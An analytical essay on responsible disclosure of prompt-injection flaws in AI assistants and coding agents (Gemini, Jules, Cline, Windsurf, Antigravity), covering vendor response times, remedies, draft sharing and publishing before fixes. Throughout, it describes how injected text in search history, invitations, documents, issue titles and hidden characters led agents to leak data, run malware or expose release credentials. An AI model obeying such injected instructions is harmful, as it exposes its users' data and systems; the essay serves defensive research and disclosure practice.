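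Tenable's next report, on 4 April 2025, went less smoothly. It concerned a version of Gemini that personalised answers using the user's search history. A malicious website could add searches to that history. Gemini would treat them as instructions and could leak the user's location or saved personal details. Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* lists the whole correspondence by date. Google classified the report as an abuse risk within a day and paid for it within six. Tenable then asked for updates four times between late April and mid-June and learned little. Google asked for a 48-hour delay on 1 July, and for two more weeks on 11 July, because its staff were working on mitigations. Tenable agreed both times and published on 25 July.

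Google evidently decided early that the report was worth paying for, so the delay came after triage, somewhere between the people who assess reports and the people who change the product. Tenable's deadline may have helped, since Google began offering dates for its next step only as publication approached, although the list can't show how much work Google was doing before then.

Tenable reported a third flaw to Google on 16 April 2025. An injected instruction could get Gemini's web-browsing tool to send the user's saved details to an attacker. According to Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*, Google announced a fix 63 days later, on 18 June, and Tenable found the next day that its attack no longer worked. Tenable later described all three flaws in *The Trifecta*, which SiliconANGLE's *‘Gemini Trifecta’ vulnerabilities in Google AI highlight risks of indirect prompt injection* (2025) covered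 on 30 September.

The security company Noma found a flaw it called GeminiJack in Gemini Enterprise, an assistant that searches a company's emails, calendars and documents. An attacker could hide instructions in a shared document, and an employee's routine search would then make Gemini collect confidential material and send it out, without the employee clicking on anything. Noma reported the flaw in June 2025 and worked with Google to resolve it by November, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* adds that Google confirmed receipt only in August, so it may not have started working on the flaw right away.

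0din, a Mozilla programme that pays for reports of flaws in generative AI, handled a report that hidden text in an email could make Gemini add a false security warning to its summary of the message. 0din published the finding in July 2025, while Google was telling reporters that it was still rolling out some of its defences.

Google's response to a later Tenable report was much weaker. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) BigQuery Cross Tenant Data Sources Exfiltration* (2026) describes a flaw in BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large datasets. An attacker could share a workspace containing a rigged Gemini assistant, and any message the victim sent to it could copy the victim's private data to where the attacker could read it. Google rated the flaw S1 for severity, paid a bounty and planned a fix by 6 March 2026. On 18 March it told Tenable that it had added a warning for users.

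| Case | Report | Fix | Publication | Days to fix | Days to publication | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Assist (Tenable) | 19 Dec 2024 | 5 March 2025 | 19 March 2025 | 76 | 90 | No clickable links in log summaries |
| "Invitation" (Nassi and colleagues) | 22 Feb 2025 | Before publication, exact date unknown | August 2025 | Unknown | At least 160 | User confirmation, link checks, classifier |
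| Search personalisation (Tenable) | 4 April 2025 | Partial at publication, exact date unknown | 25 July 2025 | Unknown | 112 | Return to an earlier model, further hardening |
| Browsing tool (Tenable) | 16 April 2025 | 18 June 2025 | 30 Sept 2025 at the latest | 63 | At most 167 | Block on sending data out through browsing |
| GeminiJack (Noma) | June 2025 | By November 2025 | 8 Dec 2025 | About five months | 161 to 190 | Separation of two products, changes to retrieval |
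| Gemini CLI (Tracebit) | 27 June 2025 | 25 July 2025 | 28 July 2025 | 28 | 31 | Corrected command checks and display |
| Email summaries (0din) | Unknown | Unknown | July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| BigQuery (Tenable) | 16 Dec 2025 | Partial, 18 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 or later | 92 | At least 92 | Warning to users |

Eight published cases are too few to measure Google's usual speed. The shortest wait was for Gemini CLI, where much of the problem was in conventional code. The program checked new commands against a list the user had already approved, but so carelessly that a harmful command could pass as a harmless one. The 92-day wait for BigQuery ended in a poor outcome, so the figure alone makes Google's response look better than it was.

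### What the different remedies stop

To steal someone's data, an attacker needs a way to get instructions into the model and a way to get the data out. Before Tenable began its work, Google had restricted the images and links that Gemini could put in its answers, because earlier attacks had used them to carry data out. Tenable explains that the browsing tool provided another way, since Gemini could send private details to an attacker's server while fetching a page, without showing anything suspicious in its reply.

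If engineers close an exit, they stop every injection that needs it, however the attacker words the instructions. They can also filter the incoming text, which may protect all the exits at once, but only against instructions that the filter detects.

Google changed Cloud Assist so that Gemini's log summaries show web addresses as plain text instead of clickable links. Ordinary code enforces this rule, so clever wording can't override it. The change blocks a whole class of attacks, but only in this one feature. An injected instruction can still put false statements in the summary, and a trusting user could copy the address by hand. Legitimate links stop working too, which matters little in a log summary but would matter a lot in a search engine.

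The change to the browsing tool is harder to assess because the public description fits two different fixes. Tenable describes the change as preventing data exfiltration through browsing "in indirect prompt injections". The tool may no longer be able to send private details to unfamiliar sites at all, which would block the whole class of attack, or Google may first have to recognise that an injection is under way, in which case the fix would block only the injections it recognises.

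Restoring an earlier model, as Google did for personalised search, gives the vendor time to work on a fix. It removes behaviour introduced by the newer model, possibly including behaviour that several unreported attacks could exploit. But the vendor presumably wanted the newer model for a reason, and the weakness can return with the next version. Tenable says the rollback "minimized the immediate risk" and that Google was still hardening related features, so in July 2025 the rollback was a mitigation with more work to follow.

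Requiring the user to confirm an action protects that action against any injection that tries to trigger it. If Gemini has to ask before opening a window, it shouldn't matter whether the instruction came from an email or an invitation. This depends on the user noticing and understanding the question, and on Google having listed the action as one that needs confirmation. It doesn't stop an injection that only changes what Gemini tells the user, as in the phishing, spam and disinformation scenarios in the "Invitation" study.

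Gemini CLI already had a confirmation prompt when Tracebit attacked it, but the program compared commands carelessly and could hide the harmful part of a command from view. Google's fix therefore repaired an existing defence.

Classifiers have the widest reach. Google can place one in front of emails, invitations and documents, and can update it without redesigning any of the products. But a classifier evaluates text, much as the model does, and will sometimes be wrong. An updated classifier may stop only the reported wording, many similar wordings, or most injections of any kind, and the vendor could truthfully say in each case that it had improved the classifier.

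Google made deeper design changes in response to GeminiJack. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it fully separated Vertex AI Search, a product for building search tools, from Gemini Enterprise, and the two no longer use the same language-model workflows. It also changed how both products work with the systems that retrieve documents. If no language model reads a document during a search, instructions in it can't take effect, so the separation comes close to a root-cause fix for Vertex AI Search. Gemini Enterprise still has to read documents to answer questions about them, so its protection depends on the less visible changes to retrieval.

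The BigQuery warning changes only what the user knows. A careful user may now hesitate before writing to an assistant that someone else set up. A user who hurries past the warning appears as exposed as before, since a warning is the only remedy Tenable lists. This might count as a mitigation, but a vendor that has rated a flaw S1 should aim for more.

None of the announced remedies was a retrained model. Retraining could help every product that uses the model, which is useful when the same weakness appears in both a calendar and a coding agent. But it is slow, and it reduces the chance that the model will follow injected instructions without eliminating it. A newer model may even be worse in some respects. Gemini 2.5, for example, was better than its predecessors at reading and obeying invisible text.

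### Why outsiders can rarely check a fix

With software that people install, anyone can check whether they have the corrected version and try the attack on it, as Tracebit did with Gemini CLI. When Gemini CLI had a separate critical flaw in 2026, ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, could publish a notice telling organisations which version contained the fix. A researcher can also keep the old version and compare it with the new one to work out what the vendor changed.

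The vendor of a hosted service can change the model, the filters and the surrounding code on the same day without telling anyone, and may release a change to some accounts before others. If an attack that worked on Monday fails on Tuesday, a researcher can't tell whether the vendor removed the weakness, blocked that particular text, or changed something unrelated that happened to stop the attack.

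Variation between runs makes this worse. If an attack fails 30 times in a row after the announced fix, a success rate above 10% is unlikely, but one of 2% is still quite possible.

Tenable's check of the browsing tool was still worth doing. The day after Google announced the fix, Tenable retried an attack that had worked before and could no longer reproduce the result. This is good evidence that Google had changed something relevant, but weaker evidence that the fix would stop a new attack, because Tenable was testing the same text that Google's engineers had been studying for two months.

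According to SC Media, Noma's blog post said that Google's fix dealt with the core confusion between instructions and content. But Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details, and he did not know whether it had cleaned the incoming documents, changed the rules for reading them or rebuilt the retrieval system. Noma may have had good reasons for its confidence, such as failed attempts to repeat the attack, but it couldn't be sure that the cause was gone without knowing what had changed.

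Google has reasons to say little, since a precise description of a classifier would help attackers get past it, and the company may be using the same defence in products that nobody has reported on yet. But it could publish more than it does. In the "Invitation" case, Google said that it had tested numerous variations of the attacks, but not how many it tested or how many still worked. Publishing the success rate before and after the change would have informed users better than the word "robust", without showing attackers what to do. The vendor could also let the finder try new variants for a week before it announces that the flaw is fixed.

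If a finder agrees to an embargo that lasts until the fix is complete, and only the vendor can tell when that is, the vendor in effect decides when the embargo ends. Setting the publication date in advance avoids this, and Project Zero has decided to stop making its deadlines depend on fixes.

A fix also doesn't help people who have already been attacked. Tracebit found that Gemini CLI's records seemed to contain only what users had typed, not the model's replies or the commands it had run. Users worried about the month before the fix could do little except search their old folders for suspicious instructions. Users of a hosted assistant depend even more on the vendor, which has most of the records and may be the only one who can tell whether anyone exploited the flaw.

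### The defences of 2025 after another attempt

The best way to test a defence is to have a capable person try to get around it. SafeBreach, where one of the "Invitation" researchers works, tried this soon after Google strengthened Gemini. It reported the results to Google on 17 August 2025, the same month the original study became public, and published them on 3 June 2026.

SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) begins by reporting that Gemini refused every time the researcher tried the earlier technique for making it use its tools. The original attack arrived through calendar invitations and this attempt came through message notifications on a phone, so Google had done more than block the invitations.

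The researcher then bypassed the new checks and reproduced almost all of the effects from the 2025 work. Gemini again controlled household devices, opened web addresses and started a video call that showed the victim to the attacker. The attack could arrive through any app that puts messages on the phone's screen, including WhatsApp, Slack and ordinary text messages. It also had new effects. Gemini could attribute a false message to one of the victim's real contacts, and the researcher could make lasting changes to its memory and schedule repeated actions, which SafeBreach had not managed in the earlier project.

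Google had relied on users to confirm sensitive actions, but SafeBreach showed that an attacker could get a "yes" from someone who didn't know what they were agreeing to. To the system, this looked like valid consent. Requiring confirmation for more actions would not have helped, because the weakness was in how Gemini established that the user had agreed.

The result also casts doubt on the assumptions behind the lower ratings in the "Invitation" paper, that an attacker would need expensive equipment and inside knowledge of the defences. SafeBreach's researcher worked out how Google's check probably behaved by trial and error, from the outside. This doesn't refute the ratings, because Google had not deployed the exact set of defences that the paper assumed, but it suggests that people who design a defence tend to overestimate how hard it is to defeat.

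Google told SafeBreach on 14 November 2025, after 89 days, that improvements to its classifier had stopped the reported attacks. SafeBreach accepts this but considers the approach inadequate. It argues that as long as one model receives both the system's instructions and outside text, an attacker only has to look legitimate enough to get through. SafeBreach sells security testing and benefits when customers worry about security, but its own result is decent evidence for the claim. Google had added several new defences in response to one set of attacks, and within months SafeBreach needed only one new idea to reproduce most of the effects.

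Google's case for layered defence accepts that any single measure will fail sometimes. Nassi and colleagues list the five layers that Google described in June 2025:

- classifiers that look for injected instructions;
- reminders to the model to keep to the user's task;
- the removal of dangerous formatting and suspicious links;
- requests for confirmation;
- notices that tell users when Google has stopped something.

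They add that these layers were either ineffective or not yet in place when they carried out their study.

If each of three layers of defense misses one attack in ten, and their misses are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. Layers also make attacks harder. Someone copying an old attack from a published write-up would probably have failed against Gemini by August 2025, and most criminals copy more attacks than they invent. Layering therefore helps ordinary users, even if a specialist can still get through.

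But the multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. An attacker who can experiment will look for a message that gets past all of them at once. A classifier and a reminder to the model may well fail on the same message, since both depend on a machine recognising malicious text. A rule against clickable links in log summaries would fail for different reasons, if at all. Google would probably gain more by combining such rules with its classifiers than by adding another classifier, though the rules also remove more of the features users want.

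Google has since adopted a defence that compares an agent's proposed action with the user's intent and a set of written rules before the action goes ahead. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* describes the system, which Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai designed. It should cover injections from any source, including ones that no classifier recognises, because an email about lunch, for example, gives an agent no reason to open a window. However, the system needs an accurate idea of what the user wants, and SafeBreach's attack worked by misleading Gemini about that.

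## Sending the write-up to the vendor before publication

Researchers often show the vendor their write-up before publishing it. The vendor has usually had the technical report for months by then, so it mainly learns from the draft how the researcher will publicly describe the flaw, its severity, and the vendor's conduct. The researcher can also ask again whether a fix is in place.

### What the researcher sends, and when

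Unlike the original report, which an engineer uses to reproduce the flaw, the write-up is for users, journalists and other researchers. It therefore explains the product, argues for a severity level, gives advice and usually includes a dated account of the correspondence. Many news articles may repeat a mistake in the write-up before anyone corrects it, whereas one in the report wastes only some of an engineer's time.

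The researcher sends the vendor the text, any screenshots and videos, and the planned publication date. It helps to ask direct questions, for example whether the fix has reached all users and whether the vendor disputes any of the facts. If the flaw is still open, the researcher can also list the details they have left out, so that the vendor can object to any remaining detail that would help an attacker.

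There is no general rule for how early to send the vendor the draft. If the vendor gets it two months before publication, the product may change in the meantime and the draft may become outdated. If it arrives the day before, there may not be time for anyone outside the press office to read it. A week is enough to check the facts and perhaps switch off a risky feature, but rarely enough to build and test a fix.

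### What the vendor may do with it

The least controversial reason to send the vendor a draft is to correct the facts. The vendor knows which versions of a product had the flaw, what a setting does by default and when a change went live, while the researcher may have had to guess. The vendor can also add context. Google commented about sandboxes on Tracebit's Gemini CLI draft, and Tracebit published the comment with its own reply.

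The vendor can also say how far the fix has got, which readers need to know because they should act differently if the flaw still works. If a mitigation is nearly ready, the vendor's engineers may be able to release it before the article appears. Its support and press staff can also prepare answers. When SecurityWeek asked Google about a flaw that Noma had found, Google confirmed that Noma's description was accurate and that it had mitigated the flaw. A vendor can confirm such details on the day of publication only if someone has already checked the description against the product.

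The vendor can also ask for more time, as Google twice did with Tenable in July 2025 while working on the search personalisation flaw. The researcher can judge such a request more easily if the vendor says what will change by the new date, for example "We need two more weeks to finish deploying the filter" rather than "we are still looking into it".

The vendor may ask the researcher to remove a working attack, and a careful researcher will often agree, but the vendor has no veto over the write-up. It is not entitled to insist that the researcher drop an embarrassing date from the timeline, lower the severity, or wait indefinitely. These limits come from custom, though, and the terms of many bug bounty programmes override them. A researcher who has accepted such terms is in a much weaker position to refuse the vendor's requests.

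### Google's terms

Google explained in December 2024 how disclosure works for AI products, because researchers had been asking. Brown and Jaycox said the process is the same as for any other flaw reported to Google. The company asks for "reasonable notice" before publication, and its staff regularly comment on and help clarify drafts that finders share beforehand.

Google's slogan, "we buy bugs, not silence", is a little too simple, because a finder who publishes too soon can lose the reward. More importantly, though, Google doesn't pay for permanent silence, which sets it apart from vendors that keep the final say over publication.

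How long researchers must wait before publishing is less clear. In its general reward rules, Google promises to respond promptly and fix flaws "in a sensible timeframe", and asks for reasonable advance notice in return. Reports from people who break this understanding usually don't qualify for a reward, though Google considers each case separately. Neither text gives a number of days. Google sometimes requests a specific period in individual cases, as when it asked the "Invitation" researchers for 90 days, but a researcher without such a request can't be sure whether publishing on day 80 would forfeit the reward. Google also has sole discretion over whether to pay.

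This vagueness gives Google some flexibility to treat flaws that are hard to fix differently from easy ones. It also gives a researcher who is waiting for payment a reason to be more accommodating than the policy requires, even if Google makes no threat.

Under the same rules, the reward panel will reconsider an amount if the finder supplies new information, such as a more serious way to use the flaw. People do find such things while writing up their work, so sending the draft may raise the reward. The rules also say that telling third parties about a flaw, for any purpose except getting it fixed, goes against the spirit of the programme. Google wrote this about brokers, who buy and sell flaw reports. Read literally, it would also cover giving a journalist the draft early, so a researcher who still hopes for a reward should ask Google before briefing the press.

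### Three posts about Jules

Google asked for drafts of the write-ups on Jules, its coding agent, and then didn't answer. Jules ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in Google's cloud, and worked on a developer's code while the developer did something else. Google released it as a public beta on 19 May 2025, and Johann Rehberger sent his first report two days later.

Embrace the Red's *Google Jules* reports that an attacker could use Jules to steal private data. A developer might ask Jules to deal with an "issue", GitHub's name for a bug report or request, and on a public project a stranger may have written it. Instructions in the issue could make Jules put private data into the address of an image or a web page, and loading that address sent the data to the attacker. Jules was supposed to show the developer a plan and get approval before starting work, but when the leak went through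 a web page, it happened before Jules had proposed a plan.

On 26 May Rehberger reported that Jules also followed instructions in invisible characters, a weakness of the Gemini models that Google had known about since February 2024. Embrace the Red's *Jules Zombie Agent* describes a further problem, reported on 1 June, in which an injected instruction could make Jules download and run malicious software that let an attacker control its virtual machine remotely. Jules had unrestricted internet access, so nothing stopped the software from connecting to the attacker's server.

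Google classified the remote-control report as an abuse risk within a few days. On 13 June it closed the ticket, saying the team was already tracking the problem. Rehberger asked when a mitigation would come and got no answer.

Google kept developing Jules in the meantime. Google's *Changelog* (2025) records that from 26 June developers could set Jules to work on a GitHub issue by adding a label to it. Jules left beta on 6 August, with higher limits for paying subscribers, and two days later it could search the web. Each change was useful to developers, but together they made Jules more likely to read something a stranger had written.

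Google asked Rehberger to share his write-ups before he published them. He sent them in the week before the first post, around the time Jules left beta, and asked about the status of the fixes. He had heard nothing by the time he published. He wrote that, as far as he could tell, Google had not fully mitigated the weaknesses.

| Subject of the post | Report (2025) | Publication (2025) | Days between | Day 90 |
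|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 21 May | 13 August | 84 | 19 August |
| Remote control | 1 June | 14 August | 74 | 30 August |
| Hidden instructions | 26 May | 15 August | 81 | 24 August |

### What a reply could have settled

The phrase "as far as I can tell" covers evidence of very different strength. On 15 August, the day he published that post, Rehberger set Jules to work on an issue that contained hidden instructions, and the attack succeeded, so that weakness was still there. He gives no date for a new test of the image and web-page leaks, so a reader knows that he believed they were still open in mid-August, but not how recently he had checked.

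Google could have resolved this in a sentence, and it could also have corrected smaller points. Jules approved its own plan if the developer didn't respond for a while, and Rehberger noticed that Google had lengthened this pause to two minutes. He gives the original pause as 30 seconds in one post and 20 seconds in the next. He also says he isn't certain that he correctly extracted the hidden instructions given to Jules's component agents. None of this changes his conclusions, but a vendor's comments are supposed to correct such details.

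The longer pause is the one relevant change visible from outside, and it helps only a little. It gives a developer more time to notice a suspicious plan, but it doesn't prevent a leak that finishes before the plan appears.

Writing the draft also helped Rehberger. While describing the web-page leak, he realised that the image leak must work before approval too. If the draft he sent included that conclusion, Google learned something that may not have been in the May report. The draft can't have included the test of 15 August, because it dated from the week before. Google had been told of the underlying weakness, so publishing the test was hardly unfair. Still, a researcher who adds a new demonstration after sharing the draft should send that as well.

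The reason for Google's silence is unknown. Its staff may not have read the drafts in time, or they may have been working on fixes that they weren't allowed to discuss. They may have decided not to fix some of the flaws. At least one of the tickets was already closed, so perhaps nobody was assigned to answer. The best response depends on the reason, which the researcher can't determine. Waiting another week would have been sensible if a fix for the leaks had been due on 20 August. But if Google planned no fix, each further day of secrecy left developers trusting an agent they might otherwise have kept away from private code.

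### Were 84 days enough?

The three posts came out six, sixteen and nine days before day 90. Rehberger could have published the leaks on 19 August, or all three posts by the end of the month. The schedule of his daily August series seems more likely to explain the dates than anything that happened to Jules.

The case for waiting is strongest for data exfiltration. Google had no earlier report of it, as far as is publicly known, and Rehberger thought the image leak was easy to fix, for example with a rule that stops the page from loading images from unapproved sites. Six days might be enough for an easy fix. Someone who holds vendors to a deadline also weakens his own position by publishing before it.

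The case is weaker for the hidden instructions, whose cause Google already knew. The delay before publication was 81 days counting from the report about Jules, or 540 counting from the one about Gemini. The fair count depends on whether one thinks Google's duty was to fix the model or to protect each product that used it, though either would have helped Jules's users.

The interval is shortest for remote control, and Google's behaviour provides the best excuse for it. Google closed the ticket after 12 days and then ignored questions about timing for two months. Closing the ticket didn't prove that Google had stopped working on the problem, since "already tracked" might have meant that a fix was on its way. But a vendor that wants the benefit of the doubt needs to say that it is working on a fix when asked.

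Ninety days is customary, but no public record shows that Rehberger had promised it to Google. The company asks for reasonable notice. It had between 74 and 84 days, plus the drafts, and Rehberger mentions no request for a delay. On balance, he met Google's stated terms, though he would have been harder to criticise if he had held the first post for another week.

On the day he reported the hidden-instruction problem to Google, Rehberger also told Anthropic about a data leak in its coding agent, Claude Code. According to the timeline in his conference slides, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025), Anthropic reported a fix on 6 June, 11 days later. That flaw lay in a list of commands that Claude Code ran without asking, which is much easier to change than a model's tendency to read invisible text. A fairer comparison is with Jules's image leak, which could also be fixed in ordinary code but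 which, as far as Rehberger could see, was still not fixed after 84 days.

### What became of the flaws

Rehberger promised to update his posts on the leaks and the hidden instructions if he learned more, and neither post has an update. Google's *Changelog* has no entry up to 22 August about fixing any of the three flaws, but it mainly lists new features, and a vendor may well leave security fixes out of such a list. Google's *Jules, our asynchronous coding agent, is now available for everyone* mentions "hundreds of bugs" fixed during the beta but doesn't name them.

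Google's undated *FAQ* tells users that Jules's virtual machine has internet access and that they are responsible for the code they run. It advises them not to store passwords and keys with their code. This advice is sound and close to Rehberger's own, but it shifts the work to users, and the *FAQ* doesn't mention that an outsider's text can take control of the agent.

In November 2025 Rehberger found that Antigravity, Google's newer coding tool, also followed instructions written in hidden characters. Embrace the Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* attributes this to Google's failure to deal with the characters in the model or its API. heise online's *39C3* reports that he repeated the point in a talk that December. By then, four months after the Jules posts and 22 months after the original report, private reports, drafts and publication had not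 led to a general fix.

The slides from that talk still list Jules among the agents with flaws that let an attacker run code. This is weak evidence that the Jules flaw was still unfixed, because the same slide lists GitHub Copilot, whose flaw Microsoft had fixed in August.

At the end of October 2026, Google announced that it was closing Jules and combining it with Antigravity (Europa Press, *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules*, 2026). People outside Google may never learn whether or when the image and web-page leaks were fixed. A one-line reply from Google to Rehberger's drafts would have put at least part of that on record.

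### The statement in the "Invitation" paper

Google was far more forthcoming about "Invitation Is All You Need", which showed that a calendar invitation could take control of Gemini. On 26 June 2025 the company asked Nassi and colleagues to include its response in the paper. They printed a short version near the beginning and the full text in an appendix, both under Google's name.

The statement gave readers a useful description of the confirmations, link checks and classifier that Google had deployed, which the researchers could not have described with the same authority. Google also says that, "in preparation for the coordinated disclosure", it brought forward mitigations that were already under way. Vendors rarely admit that an approaching publication changed their engineers' schedule. But the admission doesn't show that sending the draft made a difference, because the two sides had already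 agreed on a 90-day wait, and the date alone might have had the same effect.

The statement also has a serious fault, because it contradicts the main finding of the paper that contains it. Google calls the attacks "theoretical indirect prompt injection techniques" and repeats the word "theoretical" in the longer version, but the researchers had carried out all 14 scenarios on the live product and had sent Google videos. The paper's full title describes such attacks as "Practical and Dangerous", and its stated aim was to disprove the belief that attacks on real AI products need special access or expensive equipment.

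Google may have meant that no criminal was known to have used the attacks, which would have been worth saying directly. But "theoretical" suggests that nobody had made them work. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the statement, where Google thanks the researchers for helping it to "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack" and reports rerunning their prompts to test its defences.

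Nassi and colleagues handled this reasonably well. They kept Google's statement separate from their own text, and the link to the videos comes soon after it. They could have added a sentence pointing out the disagreement, as Tracebit did about the sandbox. A journalist who copies the vendor's quote may not read the rest.

There is no sign that Google got the researchers to soften their conclusions, since they still rated most of the risks high or critical. But a slip in their abstract will lead a hurried reader to credit Google's defences with a reduction in risk that would come from the researchers' own proposals. The abstract says that they reassessed the risk "in response to deployed mitigations" and found that it could fall to between very low and medium, and then says that Google had deployed mitigations.

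It is not known whether Google's staff noticed that wording, but they had little reason to object to it. A vendor reading a draft looks hardest for mistakes that make its product seem worse than it is, so its comments will tend to remove those mistakes and leave the ones that make the product seem better, even if everyone involved is honest. A researcher who wants a balanced check needs a second reader who has no stake in the product and has agreed to keep the details secret until publication.

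### Getting the benefit without giving up the date

Sharing a draft carries little risk once the vendor has fixed the flaw. The researcher may lose a few days to tedious correspondence, but may also avoid an embarrassing error. Both sides want readers to know that the fix works, so they have little to disagree about except tone.

Sharing the write-up is harder when the flaw is still unfixed, because the vendor then has the most to gain from a delay and the researcher most needs to know what the vendor is doing. More people also see a draft than a vulnerability report, since lawyers and press officers may want to read it, and each extra copy could leak. It makes sense to leave the working attack out of the draft, since the security team already has it in the report.

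If the researcher sends a draft and asks when it would be convenient to publish, the vendor can delay publication by not replying. If the researcher instead names the date when sending the draft and asks for comments a few days before it, they can still publish on time without the vendor's information. They can retest shortly before publishing, give the date of the test, and state that the vendor did not answer. Rehberger did most of this. His post on hidden instructions is more useful to a reader than his post on data leaks because it includes a test from the day it was published.

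Vendors who ask for drafts could promise in return to reply within a set time. Google says in general terms that it comments on drafts, but it gives no deadline. Even a commitment to say within five working days whether a fix is live, on its way or not planned would have answered Rehberger's main question without revealing anything about how Google's defences work. It would also have given him a reason to wait, if there was one.

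## Publishing while the fix is incomplete

Researchers who publish before the vendor has fixed a flaw usually give one of four reasons: the deadline has passed, the vendor has stopped answering, the vendor has declined to fix the flaw, or the vendor has already acknowledged the risk in public. Any of these may justify ending the embargo, but the researcher still has to decide how much detail to publish. A write-up can warn users about a flaw without including the payload, the text or code that carries out the attack.

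### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025, Johann Rehberger published a daily series of 29 posts called "The Month of AI Bugs". Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), the announcement on his blog, explains that he found flaws in every coding agent he examined and reported them to the vendors before publishing. Many vendors fixed them quickly, some within days, but others ignored his reports for months, and a few stopped replying. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists four posts about the coding tool Windsurf and three each about Amp, Devin, Jules and Amazon Q Developer.

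Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), the project's website, aims to draw attention to unresponsive vendors as well as to warn users. It argues that vendors need to assess reports and fix vulnerabilities faster now that attackers have AI too.

Vendors' response times varied widely. Amp's maker fixed a flaw within a few days, according to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*. Amazon took 12 days to fix one that let injected text run commands through Amazon Q Developer, according to Rehberger's slides. The maker of OpenHands was much slower. Rehberger reported a flaw in that agent on 13 March and followed up twice before the maker acknowledged the report on 30 March, according to Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*. He asked again in June, after more than 90 days. Willison dates the post to 10 August, 150 days after the report.

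In a February 2026 conference paper, Rehberger describes vendor responses that ranged from rapid fixes with CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalogue, to late fixes or none. The description of a talk by Rehberger also lists "quiet patching", or fixing a flaw without telling anyone. Amazon came close to this when it fixed the command flaw on 17 July without issuing a CVE number and published an advisory only on 7 October. Rehberger published his posts on the product in August, so people still running the old version could learn of the danger from him weeks before Amazon's advisory.

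One finder's results can't show how often vendors in general ignore reports. But many of the flaws were similar, so the vendors' responses probably differed more because of the vendors themselves than because some flaws were harder to fix.

### Missed deadlines and unanswered emails

Cline is an open-source coding agent that had more than two million downloads by the summer of 2025. On 29 May, Rehberger reported privately through the project's GitHub page that a malicious file could make Cline read a developer's passwords and send them out in the address of an image. Embrace The Red's *Cline* recounts that nobody seemed to be assessing reports sent that way. After 35 days, a public complaint about this appeared on GitHub. Someone closed it that day, but still nobody discussed the flaw. Rehberger published once 90 days had passed.

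Waiting another month would probably have achieved little. Microsoft and Amp's maker had already fixed similar leaks in their own assistants, so a remedy was available. A vendor working on a fix can give a researcher a reason to wait past day 90, but Cline had given Rehberger none. He still removed the core of the payload from his post. His advice to users could only partly protect them. Requiring approval before Cline reads a file limits what an attacker can get, but any secret already in the conversation can still leak.

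Windsurf acknowledged Rehberger's reports of 30 May within a few days but then answered none of his questions. Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* mentions that the company's chief executive and core team had recently left, which may explain the silence. Rehberger published after about three months, again with the payloads removed. Windsurf then told him it would work on fixes but gave no date.

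Two security companies were also waiting for Windsurf that summer. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025) describes a leak through the same web-reading tool that Rehberger had used. Tenable reported it on 15 July, and Windsurf replied for a while. On 18 August Windsurf put the flaw in its queue, and on 5 September it said it was "still thinking through a solution" and believed that existing measures helped. One of these was a dialog asking whether the user trusts the folder's authors. Tenable objected that a user who answers no can't use the assistant at all, and suggested making the tool ask for approval. In October it twice reminded Windsurf that it would publish on the 13th, day 90. It published on the 14th, with a working attack and no solution.

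HiddenLayer (2025) reported a similar leak on 1 August, got no response, and published 77 days later. It too printed a working prompt, and found that the attack succeeded even when the user had switched off automatic execution.

Rehberger's posts led Windsurf to promise a fix, but as far as Tenable could tell in mid-October, it had not released one. His redactions became much less useful that month, because anyone could now copy an attack on Windsurf from one of the other two write-ups. Neither company behind those write-ups needed to publish the attack text to warn users. Windsurf already had it, and a customer who wanted it for a test could have asked for it privately. A skilled attacker could probably have written something similar from Rehberger's description, but less skilled attackers had to wait until the text was published in October.

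### A fix on the day of publication

Cline still wasn't reading its security reports in January 2026. The month before, its maintainers had set up an AI agent to sort the issues posted on its GitHub page. In *Clinejection* (2026), a researcher who writes as adnanthekhan explains that anyone with a GitHub account could take control of this agent by putting instructions in the title of an issue. The attacker could then steal the credentials Cline used to release updates, and use them to send malware to millions of developers.

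The researcher reported the vulnerability to Cline on 1 January, through GitHub's private channel and by email. Three more attempts, including a message to the chief executive, produced only a ticket number. The researcher published the write-up on 9 February, 39 days after the first report, and Cline removed the agent the same day. Cline later called its response time "unacceptable".

Thirty-nine days is a short wait by the usual standard. But Cline's release system had failed between 31 January and 3 February in ways that suggested someone had already broken in, which was another reason to publish quickly.

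After the write-up appeared, Cline tried to cancel all the exposed credentials, but it deleted the wrong one and left a stolen one working. On 17 February someone used the stolen credential to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed another program on users' machines. That version was available for about eight hours.

This happened eight days after publication, but the credential was probably stolen before the researcher's write-up appeared. Signs of a break-in predate the write-up, and Cline closed off the attack route the day it was published. If the theft did come first, publication gave Cline a chance to cancel the credential before anyone misused it. Including a sample of a malicious title was still an unnecessary risk, because Cline's immediate remedy was to switch the agent off, and it could have done that from a description alone.

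### Antigravity and its known issues

Google released its coding tool Antigravity on 18 November 2025. Google had built it on code licensed from Windsurf, so Rehberger tested it for the flaws he had reported to Windsurf in May and found that many were still present. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded!*, published a week after the launch, describes five flaws, including two ways to leak a developer's files and one way to run commands on the developer's machine.

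A week gave Google very little time to fix anything, but Windsurf had received the original reports almost six months earlier, and Rehberger had described the flaws publicly in August. Any attacker who had read those posts could try the same ideas on Antigravity on its first day, so staying silent would mainly have kept the news from people just installing it. Rehberger withheld the payloads and told users how to reduce the risk, for example by approving commands themselves and disabling dangerous tools. It seems sensible that he treated flaws he had not discussed before differently, keeping them back until Google fixed them, refused to fix them or ran out of time.

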